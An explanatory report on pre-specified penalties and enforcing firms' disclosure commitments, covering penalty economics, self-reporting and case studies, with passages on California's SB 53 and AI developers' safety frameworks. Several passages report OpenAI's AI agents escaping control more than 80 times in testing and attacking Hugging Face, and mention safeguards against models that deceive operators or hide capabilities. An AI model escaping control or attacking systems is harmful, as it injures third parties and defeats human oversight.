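# Pre-specified penalties and the transparent enforcement of firms' commitments

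## What is a pre-specified penalty, and what is it supposed to achieve?

A pre-specified penalty is a sanction whose amount, schedule or formula lawmakers set before anyone breaks the rule. A parking fine is a familiar example, since the driver can read the amount on the sign. Governments attach such penalties to many duties, including a company's duty to publish what it will do and then do it. Legislators have used this kind of duty for decades in fields as different as company accounting and factory pollution, and since 2025 they have begun to apply it to the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

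OpenAI, one of those companies, provided an early test in February 2026, when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades the dangers of its models and lists safeguards for each grade, and its chief executive said this model was the first to reach the "high" grade for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of skipping safeguards that the framework lists for that grade. Those safeguards guard against a model that deceives its operators or hides what it can do. OpenAI denied any breach. It said the safeguards apply only when a model has both high cyber capability and the ability to work alone over long periods, and it believed this model lacked the second. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous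 and that it had only proxies for such autonomy, not a definitive test. A lawyer at Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

A year earlier, the dispute could have brought OpenAI little more than bad press. Since January 2026, however, a California statute known as SB 53 has required large developers to follow their own published frameworks. Under section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code, a developer that departs from its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. In February, nobody could have told OpenAI how large the penalty for its alleged departure would be.

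### Promises and the two kinds of transparency

A commitment here is a firm's stated promise about its future conduct. The firm may volunteer it, negotiate it with a regulator, or make it because a law requires it. OpenAI's framework began as a voluntary commitment and later gained legal force. A firm can go wrong by publishing nothing, publishing something false, or breaking its promise. Anyone who looks for the document can usually tell if it is missing. False statements and broken promises are harder to establish because an outsider has to compare the document with what happens inside the company.

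In this debate, "transparency" can mean either firm disclosure or enforcement transparency. Firm disclosure is information that a firm must publish or report about itself. *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil's study of eighteen such policies, calls this "targeted transparency", in which a government compels companies to release specific facts for a specific purpose, such as reducing injuries or fraud against investors. Enforcement transparency means that the regulator publishes its own inspections, findings and sanctions. It is closer to the older right-to-know laws, which give the public access to the government's files rather than the company's.

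Firms can disclose a lot while the state reveals very little about its enforcement. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Nine months later, the office sued OpenAI over a different matter, a July 2026 cyberattack by the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI had admitted to the office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is higher than anything the company had told the public, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The complaint presents one side's case and no court has tested it, but on this point the public learned more from the Attorney General's office than from OpenAI.

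### The forms a sanction can take

| Form | How the amount comes about | What the firm knows beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | One sum for every violation | The sum |
| Daily rate | A sum for each day the breach lasts | The rate, and so the total for any given length |
| Schedule by severity | A published list that matches grades of breach to sums | The sum for each grade |
| Share of turnover | A stated percentage of the firm's revenue | The percentage, and roughly the sum |
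| Forfeited bond | The firm deposits money and loses it on breach | The sum, which it has already handed over |
| Cap with discretion | A regulator or court picks any figure up to a legal maximum | The maximum |
| No stated amount | A court decides afterwards, or nobody does | Nothing definite |

A penalty is pre-specified, roughly, if the firm's accountant could calculate it the day before the violation, knowing exactly what the firm was about to do wrong. She could do this for a fixed amount, a daily rate, a severity schedule, a flat share of turnover or a bond, but she would have no basis for a calculation where the law names no amount.

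California's code contains several of these forms. Under section 22757.4, a provider that violates the chapter owes $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a 200-day breach costs $1 million. Under the 2022 California Code, social media companies that fail to post their terms of service or to send the Attorney General a required report owe up to $15,000 per violation per day, which is a maximum rather than a fixed amount.

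A penalty cap only partly passes the accountant's test. She can rule out anything above the maximum, and a legislature that sets a low maximum has in effect promised leniency, but she still has to guess where below the maximum the penalty will fall. Section 16755.1, from the state's antitrust law, allows up to $1 million per violation and requires the court to weigh the seriousness of the misconduct and the number, persistence and duration of the violations, among other things. These factors narrow her guess but don't give her a number. SB 53's penalty clause gives her less to go on. It ties the amount to severity, but a severity schedule would also need a scale of severity and a rule on whether releasing a model without its safeguards counts as one violation or as one for every day the model stays on the market, and the clause has neither.

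Unlike the other kinds, share-of-turnover penalties grow with the size of the firm. A fine of 1 percent of turnover is $5 million for a company that takes in $500 million a year and $500 million for one that takes in $50 billion. A flat $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of turnover for the smaller company and 0.002 percent for the larger. A bond is posted in advance, so the firm has to argue to get its money back, whereas with a fine the state has to argue to collect.

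The last row of the table describes most voluntary promises. In the autumn of 2025, Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported that Elon Musk's AI company had released a model in violation of a safety policy it had published in August. SB 53, which would have been the first American law to set a financial penalty for such a lapse, was then days old and not yet in force. A lawsuit can also combine these forms. In the Hugging Face case, the Attorney General is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), and no statute specified that second sum in advance.

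A pre-specified penalty settles how much a regulator demands, but the regulator still decides whether to bring a case. If an Attorney General never sues, firms will not pay the fine, whatever its size.

### The expected penalty

For a firm weighing whether to keep a promise, the figure in the statute matters less than that figure discounted by the chance of having to pay it. The expected penalty is the probability *p* that the firm incurs the sanction, multiplied by the sanction's size *F*:

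expected penalty = *p* × *F*

Suppose that a developer would save $400,000 by skipping a round of safety tests it has promised to run, and that the law sets a fixed fine of $1 million. Outsiders notice half of such breaches, and the regulator sues in 40 percent of those cases and wins half of its suits. The probability *p* that a breach is penalized is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.1, and the expected penalty is $100,000. A developer that cared only about money would skip the tests. If better inspection and clearer wording raised *p* to 0.5, the expected penalty would be $500,000 and running the tests would be cheaper. If the law instead capped the fine at $1 million and courts awarded $300,000 on average, the expected penalty at the original *p* would be only $30,000, and the developer could not be sure even what the average award would be.

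The calculation also has to account for wrongful sanctions, which are penalties imposed on firms that complied. OpenAI would suffer one if a court fined it over GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's own reading of the framework were correct. If a complying developer in the example still ran a 2 percent risk of the fine, keeping the promise would lower its expected penalty by only $80,000, from $100,000 to $20,000. The formula leaves out legal fees, lost customers and embarrassment, any of which may matter more to a firm than the fine. It also assumes that a firm is indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss, though boards often are not.

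### Three strengths of one claim

People who say that transparency needs fixed penalties may mean any of three things, and evidence that settles one may have no bearing on the others.

The mildest claim is that, other things equal, more firms disclose, and disclose truthfully, when they face a fixed penalty, known in advance, for failing to do so. The best evidence would come from comparing a single disclosure duty before and after a fixed sanction was introduced, or in two places that differ only in the sanction. The claim would gain support if filings became more complete and more accurate, and lose support if nothing changed or if firms complied by writing emptier documents. But legislatures that raise the penalty, *F*, tend to hire inspectors in the same year, which raises the probability of detection, *p*, so the two effects are hard to separate.

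A much stronger claim is that transparency works only if penalties are specified in advance. One well-documented disclosure rule that worked without a pre-set penalty would refute this as a universal law. Fung and colleagues come close to providing one. They began as skeptics and concluded that some of the policies they studied were costly failures while others were clearly effective. They attributed the difference to whether people received facts in a form, and at a time, that let them act. On that account, losing customers can discipline a firm as a fine would. But the policies were government mandates, which commonly have some legal sanction behind them, so the finding does not quite settle the question. The natural evidence for the claim is disclosure rules that failed when their penalties were small or unused, but these failures show only that weak penalties can be ineffective. Showing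 that the amount must also be fixed beforehand would require cases in which large but discretionary penalties failed too.

Finally, the claim that fixed penalties are enough by themselves is the easiest to challenge, because when *p* is close to zero, so is *p* × *F*, whatever fine the statute sets. A firm can also owe nothing if it publishes an accurate document on time that no reader can interpret. Enron, the energy trader that collapsed in 2001 after its executives hid huge losses from investors, was subject to what Fung and colleagues call the nation's oldest and most trusted transparency system. Prosecutors treated the case as fraud, but the threat of prosecution had not deterred the executives. This is evidence against relying on sanctions alone, though only indirect evidence about fixed ones. Supporting the claim would require a case where a fixed fine was introduced with no new inspectors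 and no organized readers, and disclosures still became both accurate and useful.

### What AI developers promise, and what outsiders can see

A frontier AI framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. It usually contains what a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not. In the primer's example, a model can coach a malicious user through making a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer may release it only in settings where even a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and may store it only where thieves would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic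 had all voluntarily published such frameworks by mid-2024. SB 53 now requires one from every large developer, and Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* lists what it must describe, including the thresholds for dangerous capability, the safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the response to safety incidents and the risks from the company's internal use of its models. The developer still chooses the thresholds and the safeguards. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, presents this as a deliberate bargain in which companies design the practices because they have the expertise, and government bodies check their claims. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* is more critical, arguing that firms assess their own compliance against standards they wrote themselves.

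Such a promise is hard to check because its "if" is a fact about a model that often only the developer can test. After the Hugging Face attack in July, outside experts told Fortune (2026) that an unreleased OpenAI model seemed to have reached "critical", the framework's top grade for cyber danger, which requires safeguards before development continues. They relied on the framework's text and news of the attack, and one could only ask whether OpenAI disputed the grade. Some of what developers report goes to the state rather than directly to the public. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) says that developers send summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months. The July attack triggered no disclosure rule, and OpenAI revealed its part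 in it voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which draws on Politico's reporting. Even a subpoena may not produce much information. The California Attorney General describes OpenAI's response as a handful of public material, blog posts and redacted messages, while the company told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and would continue sharing information with the state. A developer can also find out later than others that it has broken a promise to monitor its models. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

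## How large must a penalty be before a firm discloses?

A firm that owes the public a document can publish it or stay silent, and either choice costs money. Publishing takes staff time and legal review, *C*, and then the firm loses whatever the contents cost it in lawsuits and lost business, *L*. Silence brings the expected penalty, *p* × *F*, and a reputational cost, *R*, because customers and investors may think worse of a firm that has published nothing. A firm that cares only about money discloses when silence would cost at least as much as publication:

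*p* × *F* + *R* ≥ *C* + *L*

Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, starts from the simpler comparison of compliance costs with the expected penalty. Similar factories face similar costs when they have to fit a filter to a chimney. The cost of complying with a duty to disclose can differ even between similar firms, because *L* depends on what the firm has been doing and is largest for firms with the most to disclose.

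### One fine, two companies

Suppose two chemical companies must each publish a list of last year's spills. One had a single small spill and would lose $20,000 of business by disclosing it. The other had dozens of spills and would lose $2 million in canceled contracts and lawsuits. Outsiders can't tell the two apart, so either company would lose the same $40,000 from damage to its reputation if it stayed silent. The law sets a flat fine of $100,000 for not publishing the list, and half of the companies that stay silent end up paying it.

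| | Clean company | Leaky company |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the list, *C* | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Loss from what it reveals, *L* | $20,000 | $2,000,000 |
| **Total cost of publishing** | $70,000 | $2,050,000 |
| Expected penalty, *p* × *F* | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Reputational cost of silence, *R* | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| **Total cost of silence** | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Smallest fine that makes it publish | $60,000 | $4,020,000 |

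Only the clean company publishes its list. Any flat fine between $60,000 and $4.02 million has the same result, so a legislature could raise the fine thirtyfold, to $3 million, and the leaky company still wouldn't publish. A real industry also has many companies between these two extremes, and there a higher fine changes the behavior of only those whose cost of complying lies between the old expected penalty and the new one. As Heyes points out, the number of such companies depends on how compliance costs are spread across the industry.

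The table overstates the fine needed, because an agency that catches the leaky company will normally make it publish the list as well as pay. The company therefore risks *F* + *L* by staying silent, and the smallest fine that would make it disclose falls to $2.02 million. Detection also becomes more valuable. If the agency caught 80 percent of silent companies instead of half, a fine of $512,500 would be enough.

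### Silence as bad news

So far *R* has stayed at $40,000. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published arguments that imply *R* can grow until fines are unnecessary. Suppose investors know that the values of companies in an industry are spread evenly between $0 and $100 million. Companies can publish their value for free, but they can't publish a false figure. If every company stayed silent, investors would pay the average, $50 million, for any of them. Companies worth more than that would publish to get their full price. Investors would then realize that the silent companies were worth at most $50 million and offer $25 million, so companies worth between $25 million and $50 million would publish too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the least valuable company has no reason to publish, and investors can infer its value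 from its silence.

Unraveling stops early when investors can't tell whether a silent company is hiding something or has no information to publish. *Enforcement and disclosure* (Franke and Simons, 2023) builds on older models of this situation. By its formula, if a quarter of companies are uninformed, informed companies in the bottom third of the range can stay silent. Investors will pay about $33 million for any silent company, which is more than these companies would get by telling the truth.

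Incidents at AI companies fit this description. An outsider who sees no incident report can't tell whether a developer had no incident, hid one, or had one it hadn't yet noticed, as OpenAI says it did in July. A missing safety framework is easier to interpret, because everyone knows that a large developer must have one.

Unraveling also requires an audience that notices a company's silence and can penalize it. The people who live beside the leaky plant may care most about its spills, but if they buy nothing from the company and own none of its shares, *R* stays small. Companies must also be unable to lie, which is reasonable to assume about audited accounts but not about promises that only the company can check.

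Fines and reputation also affect each other. Franke and Simons model an industry in which companies valued below a threshold must disclose. The regulator is more likely to catch companies that hide worse news, and it imposes larger penalties on them. Under these rules, the companies with the worst news disclose and those just below the threshold stay silent, the opposite of what happens under a flat fine. Even with the model's maximum detection and a penalty equal to the amount by which investors overvalued the company, only half of the informed companies that must disclose do so.

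In a weak regime where about 17 percent of these companies disclose, Franke and Simons's formula implies that raising the penalty by half lifts the share to 33 percent, while raising the intensity of detection by half lifts it to 44 percent. They attribute the difference, as in the chemical example, to detection exposing the secret as well as triggering the penalty.

However, stronger enforcement also led some companies with good news to stop publishing it, because there were fewer bad companies among the silent ones and investors judged silence less harshly. In Franke and Simons's numerical runs, total disclosure fell, although share prices on average moved closer to the companies' true values. A regulator who raises the expected penalty may therefore weaken the reputational pressure that already pushes companies to disclose.

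### Large fines and few inspectors

If firms respond to the product *p* × *F*, a government can cut the probability and raise the fine to match. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) made this trade-off central to the economics of enforcement. A $4.02 million fine that half of silent companies pay and a $40.2 million fine that 5 percent of them pay both cost a silent company $2.01 million on average. Because inspectors draw salaries and raising a statutory fine costs the state almost nothing, the cheapest policy is to employ few inspectors and set enormous fines, which is tempting for duties that outsiders can hardly check.

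One problem with relying on large fines is that legislatures cap them, and have reasons to. Heyes quotes the economist Winston Harrington, who wrote that severe penalties that regulators rarely impose "might seem capricious and unfair." Under a cap of $1 million, the figure in California's SB 53, the leaky company would stay silent even if the regulator were certain to catch it, as long as the fine were the only penalty. If the regulator also forced the company to publish, it would need to catch 67 percent of silent companies to make disclosure worthwhile for the company.

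A firm may also lack the money to pay a penalty. Steven Shavell analyzed this problem in 1986, and the literature calls such firms "judgment proof." A company with $500,000 in assets can lose only that much, so a $4 million fine deters it no more than a $500,000 fine would. Large corporations can also limit what they stand to lose. Heyes cites evidence from Ringleb and Wiggins that American companies put their most hazardous work into subsidiaries with few assets, which shields the parent company from claims.

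Limited liability also affects how much a company tests a product before launch. A company that would earn $10 million from a product and could lose at most $20 million if it caused a disaster breaks even at a 50 percent chance of disaster. If the disaster would do $100 million of damage and the public would gain $15 million from a safe product, the public breaks even at 15 percent. Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, prove that in cases like this the company tests too little, even when the regulator sets every penalty at the maximum. They also show that a regulator can get the company to test more by using a schedule that lowers the penalty for a disaster as the evidence of safety gathered before launch increases. Such a schedule is still a pre-specified penalty, but the highest penalty applies only to companies that launched with little evidence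 of safety.

Large fines also give firms a reason to spend money on avoiding payment. Heyes surveys models in which polluters can hire lawyers to get a fine reduced or build plants that are hard to inspect. In some of these models a higher fine leads to more pollution, because the extra spending on evasion outweighs the extra caution. His own work on hard-to-inspect plants led him to recommend fewer but more thorough inspections.

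### When confession costs more than concealment

The leaky company's fine was only for staying silent. Often what a firm is hiding also carries a penalty, and how the two penalties compare matters more than the size of either. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, Stigler (1974) used the term marginal deterrence for the extra punishment an offender risks by committing a worse offense instead of a lesser one. If a thief will lose his hand whether he steals five dollars or five thousand, the punishment gives him no reason to steal the smaller amount.

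Hiding a serious spill is a worse offense than the spill itself. Suppose a spill carries a $3 million penalty, hiding it adds $1 million, and the regulator discovers a quarter of hidden spills. Disclosing the spill costs the company $3 million for certain, while hiding it costs 0.25 × $4 million, or $1 million on average, so the company hides it. If legislators double the penalty for the spill itself, disclosing costs $6 million and hiding costs $1.75 million on average, which gives the company more reason to hide the spill than before. With the original $3 million penalty, the added penalty for hiding would have to exceed $9 million before disclosing cost less.

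Heyes gives two examples from the pollution literature. A coastguard may not want very heavy penalties for oil spills, because tanker captains would stop reporting spills and the cleanup would start late. In a model by Livernois and McKenna, a factory whose pollution control machine has come unplugged has to plug it back in if it reports the fault, so harsh fines for the pollution lead to fewer reports and more machines left unplugged.

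### A discount for reporting

The regulator can lower the fine for companies that report their own spills instead of raising the fine for concealment to $9 million. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how. The company with the spill expects to lose $1 million by hiding it, so it will report if the regulator charges $990,000 to any company that reports its own spill. That is about two thirds less than the $3 million penalty, but it hardly makes spilling cheaper, because a company that planned to hide its spills already expected to pay only $1 million for each.

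Kaplow and Shavell identify two gains. The regulator saves money because it no longer has to find the spills that companies report. Companies also bear less risk, since they pay $990,000 for certain instead of facing a one-in-four chance of losing $4 million.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers a discount of this kind. Its Audit Policy lowers punitive fines for firms that promptly disclose and correct the violations they find. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) explains the reason for the policy: companies can inspect themselves more cheaply and effectively than the agency can, but many don't because they fear the agency will use the results against them. Arlen and Kraakman, writing in the *New York University Law Review*, favor a broader version, with high penalties for corporate wrongdoing and reductions for firms that take steps to prevent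 and report it. The penalties need to start high because a discount on a small fine gives a firm little reason to disclose.

A regulator can easily make the discount too generous. If it charged only $400,000 for a reported spill, a company that saved $700,000 by skimping on maintenance could spill, report it and still gain $300,000. With a $990,000 penalty, the company would lose money. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) make this objection to discounts for self-reporting and for compliance programs in *Profitable Misconduct*. They find that, where deterrence is already weak, such discounts can increase the harm by making misconduct more profitable. In their analysis, managers' pay contracts often weaken penalties further, including those aimed at the managers themselves.

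A discount also doesn't reduce *L*. Suppose news of the spill would cost the company $2 million in contracts. Even if the regulator waived the penalty entirely, confession would cost $2 million, while concealment would cost 0.25 × ($4 million + $2 million), or $1.5 million, so the company would still hide the spill. To get a report, the regulator would have to waive the penalty for the spill and triple the fine for concealment, to $3 million. This may be the more realistic case for AI developers, who may lose far more from customers' and investors' reactions to an incident than from any fine under a $1 million cap.

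### Making a small fine go further

The calculations above assume that a firm deciding whether to disclose will never meet the regulator again. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Harrington, 1988) starts from American pollution records that this assumption can't explain. According to figures that Heyes repeats, the Connecticut authorities recorded about 800 violations in an average year and imposed penalties in 21 cases, averaging $221 each. That comes to less than $6 per known violation, yet firms complied most of the time. Harrington's explanation was that a regulator can get more compliance from a small fine by treating firms according to their record.

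Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, turned his scheme into a laboratory game. In the game, compliance costs a firm 200 per period, and the regulator sorts firms into two groups.

1. In the lenient group, the regulator inspects a firm with a probability of 20 percent and fines a violator 50.
2. A firm that fails an inspection there moves to the strict group, where the probability of inspection is 50 percent and the fine is 300.
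3. A firm that passes an inspection in the strict group has a 90 percent chance of going back to the lenient one.

A firm in the lenient group violates because it saves 200 and expects to pay only 10. In the strict group it expects to pay 150 if it violates, which is still less than 200, so it would keep violating if it considered only the current period. But complying in the strict group also gives the firm a 45 percent chance (0.5 × 0.9, where 0.9 is the chance that the game continues for another period) of returning to the lenient group, where it can again violate at an expected penalty of 10. That prospect is worth about 112 to the firm. Complying therefore gains it 262 (150 + 112) at a cost of 200, so it complies. Economists call this extra incentive "enforcement leverage".

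Harrington's result depends on firms having a good enough chance of leaving the strict group. If a firm that passes inspection has only a 10 percent chance of release, complying until release costs it about 1,740 in total, compared with 1,500 for violating forever, so it stops complying. The strict group must also have a fine, because otherwise a firm could violate there without penalty and would have no reason to leave. The rules for moving between groups can influence a firm only if it knows them and believes that the regulator will follow them. Harrington's result thus weakens the claim that a penalty must be large, but it supports setting the terms in advance, because the two groups amount to a schedule of penalties that rise as a firm's record worsens.

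Leverage produces only partial compliance. In the example, the firm spends about 69 percent of its time in the lenient group, where it violates, and complies the remaining 31 percent. Without the scheme, it would never comply. The 114 students who played the game responded less sharply than the theory predicts. For the strict group, at a compliance cost of 200, the theory predicts that everyone violates when the chance of release is 10 percent and nobody does when it is 90 percent. The students violated 49 percent and 37 percent of the time, respectively.

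Evidence from real factories is more favorable. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, studied the enforcement of American clean air law, under which the EPA labels the worst offenders "high priority violators" and subjects them to more inspections and higher fines. A Texas oil refinery got the label in 2011 after a leak, and the label doubled its fine for another minor release the next year. It lost the label in 2013, after investing twice in pollution control and monitoring. Blundell and colleagues used seven years of records on nearly every plant in the most polluting industries to estimate what would happen if the EPA stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly. Damage from pollution would rise by 164 percent if fines stayed the same, and fines would have to rise by 519 percent to keep the damage constant. These figures come from a simulation, since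 the EPA has not abandoned the policy, but they suggest that a regulator can limit pollution with much smaller fines if it punishes repeat offenders more harshly.

Harrington's model is less secure than this evidence. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, noted that the model assumes that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs, and showed that its result need not hold without those assumptions. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, offered a different explanation for the Connecticut pattern. Suppose compliance costs a company 15 at each of two plants and the maximum fine is 10 per plant. If the agency enforces strictly at both, the company will not comply at either, because it would rather pay 20 in fines than 30 for compliance. If the agency offers to overlook one plant in return for compliance at the other,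 the company accepts, because it pays only 15. An outsider would see the same mixture of tolerance and compliance that Harrington set out to explain.

Harrington's scheme suits disclosures that firms must make repeatedly. A regulator could audit every filing from a company that had once hidden a spill, and audit it less often only after it had passed an audit. The prospect of a few years of audits might well persuade a company to report minor spills. It would have much less effect on a company with a single ruinous secret, which might prefer many years of audits to disclosing it.

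## What happened when disclosure rules carried small or unused penalties?

A disclosure rule with a weak sanction can fail because the fine is too small (a low *F* in the disclosure inequality), because the regulator hardly ever imposes it (a low *p*), or because nobody uses what firms publish (a low *R*). All three causes can leave the public with a missing or useless document, but they need different remedies. Three American rules and one British rule have been in force long enough to help separate them.

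| Rule | Stated penalty | Penalties imposed | Measured compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital prices, since 2021 | At first up to $300 a day; since 2022 up to $5,500 a day for the largest hospitals | 28 by March 2026 | Between 21 and 70 percent since late 2022, depending on who counts and when |
| US clinical trial results, under a 2007 law | Up to $10,000 a day | None by April 2026 | 64 percent of due trials in 2019, including late reports; about 70 percent in 2026 |
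| New York City hiring algorithms, since 2023 | Up to $1,500 per violation per day | Enforcement actions rare | Unknown; 5 percent of sampled employers had posted an audit |
| UK modern slavery statements, under a 2015 law | No fine | None | Under two thirds of firms, by a 2019 estimate |

### Hospital prices and an eighteenfold increase

Since January 2021, American hospitals have had to post both a computer-readable file of prices for every service, including the rates negotiated with each insurer, and a list or price estimator for common services that patients can schedule in advance. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the largest public health insurance programs, enforces the rule. In the first year, a hospital that posted nothing could be fined at most $300 a day, or $109,500 a year, regardless of its size. By mid-July 2021 CMS had sent about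 165 warning letters, and in August it confirmed that it had not fined any hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS holding off on hospital price disclosure penalties*.

In January 2022 CMS tied the maximum daily penalty to hospital size. According to the Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *Hospital Price Transparency Fine Enforcement in 2025* (2025), hospitals with more than 550 beds now risk up to $5,500 a day, and those with 31 to 550 beds risk $10 per bed per day. The maximum stayed at $300 for hospitals with 30 beds or fewer. One of the first two fines, against Northside Hospital Atlanta, covered days before and after the change. CMS's public list of penalty notices, *Enforcement Actions*, shows that the penalty runs from September 2, 2021, and that the notice is dated June 7, 2022. The hospital owed $883,180, which works out to 121 days at $300 and 158 days at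 $5,360. At the old rate, the same breach would have cost it $83,700.

Compliance did rise after the penalty increase. Two CMS officials, Seshamani and Jacobs (2023), reported in *Hospital Price Transparency* that 27 percent of the hospitals CMS sampled in early 2021 met both requirements, compared with 70 percent in late 2022. But CMS took its first sample within weeks of the rule's start, so some of the hospitals that failed may have been late. They then had nearly two years to build their files, and CMS sent warnings throughout that period.

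Others who checked compliance with the same rule got much lower figures. PatientRightsAdvocate.org, a campaign group, put full compliance at 5.6 percent in July 2021, 36 percent in July 2023 and 21 percent in November 2024. The 2024 drop came after CMS introduced a stricter file format, so hospitals may have been failing stricter requirements rather than posting less. Much of the disagreement over compliance is about how to treat blank cells. The campaign group fails a hospital whose file leaves out many negotiated rates, while the American Hospital Association argues that a blank can be correct because some contracts set no dollar price for a service. The federal health department's Inspector General audited 100 hospitals and estimated in November 2024 that 46 percent of hospitals nationally did not comply.

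Both the CMS and campaign-group counts show that compliance improved between 2021 and 2023, but neither isolates the effect of the fine. Comparing hospitals across the rule's size tiers would be a better test. The maximum fine didn't rise for hospitals with 30 beds or fewer, so if the bigger fine drove the improvement, larger hospitals should have improved more. This comparison would remove whatever affected all hospitals equally, such as having more time to prepare, but it would still need to adjust for smaller hospitals having fewer staff to build the file.

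The probability of a fine stayed low throughout. CMS had issued 28 fines by March 2026. If the Inspector General's estimate is right, about 2,700 hospitals were out of compliance, so roughly one in a hundred was fined. Holy Cross Hospital was fined $4,230 a day for 77 days, or $325,710, and challenged the fine before the HHS Departmental Appeals Board (*Holy Cross Hospital, DAB CR6830*, 2026). A 1 percent chance of a fine that size costs a hospital about $3,300 on average. In 2019, when it wrote the rule, CMS estimated that compliance would cost each hospital about $12,000 in the first year, which hospitals considered far too low. On these rough figures, a hospital that cared only about money and ignored its reputation would not have posted its prices, even after the increase.

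Even the 1 percent figure overstates the risk for a hospital that responds to CMS's warnings. According to America's Essential Hospitals, a trade association, CMS generally gives a hospital 90 days after a warning to correct the problem. If that fails, CMS can ask for a corrective plan, which the hospital has 45 days to submit. CMS considers a fine only after that. A hospital can therefore publish nothing until a warning arrives, then comply and pay nothing. Its expected penalty for the months before it complied is zero whether the fine is $300 or $5,500 a day. The larger fine only makes it more expensive to ignore CMS's warnings.

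In April 2023 CMS announced that it would automatically fine hospitals that submitted their corrective plans late or failed to complete them within 45 days, and that it would skip the warning for hospitals that had posted no file or no list (American Hospital Association, *CMS announces changes to hospital price transparency enforcement process*, 2023). By then CMS had sent more than 730 warnings and 269 requests for corrective plans but had fined only four hospitals, according to OR Manager (2023). It issued ten more fines between July and September, then none for nine months, and its list shows only three for all of 2024. The lull could mean that hospitals were completing their plans on time, or that CMS was opening fewer cases, since an official still has to check a hospital's website before an automatic fine can follow.

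Fines became more frequent in 2025, when CMS issued ten, several of them to very small hospitals. Bucktail Medical Center in Pennsylvania, which has 30 or fewer beds, owed $75,582, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *6 hospitals fined for alleged price transparency violations* (2025). The Missouri Rural Health Information Center counts nine hospitals with 30 or fewer beds among the 27 fined by the end of that year, so a third of the fines fell on hospitals whose maximum penalty had never gone up. Between April and early June 2026, CMS sent noncompliance letters to 519 hospitals across every state except Alaska, according to the accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars (2026). The letters appear to have been warnings.

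### Clinical trials and a fine that nobody has paid

The rule on reporting clinical trial results has done poorly despite its large potential fines, which suggests that small fines are not the main problem. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors of many drug and device trials to submit their results to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within a year of collecting the last data on the trial's main outcome. Sponsors that don't can be fined up to $10,000 a day (Clinical Leader, 2026). A full year of fines at that rate would total $3.65 million, which would matter to most drug companies and be catastrophic for a university department.

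*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) used the registry's data to check all 4,209 trials whose results were due. It found that 41 percent had reported within the one-year deadline. Including late reports, the share was 64 percent, which left more than a third with no results. Compliance was not improving, and DeVito and colleagues thought this was probably because regulators did not enforce the law.

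When a sponsor appears to have broken clinical trial disclosure rules, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first sends a "pre-notice", a letter that invites the sponsor to correct the problem voluntarily. If the sponsor doesn't, the agency reviews the case and may issue a formal notice of noncompliance, a civil penalty or both, according to the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page. The daily penalty accumulates only if the violation continues for more than 30 days after the agency has notified the sponsor. Columbia Gorge News reported that, as of April 2026, the FDA had issued 232 pre-notices since 2013, eight formal notices since 2021 and no civil penalties.

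Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to publish the pre-notices and start imposing fines. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA put the pre-notices online but refused to impose fines, citing its discretion. In March 2026 it sent messages to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to be missing results or hadn't finished the registry's quality review. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote that these messages were not formal notices either.

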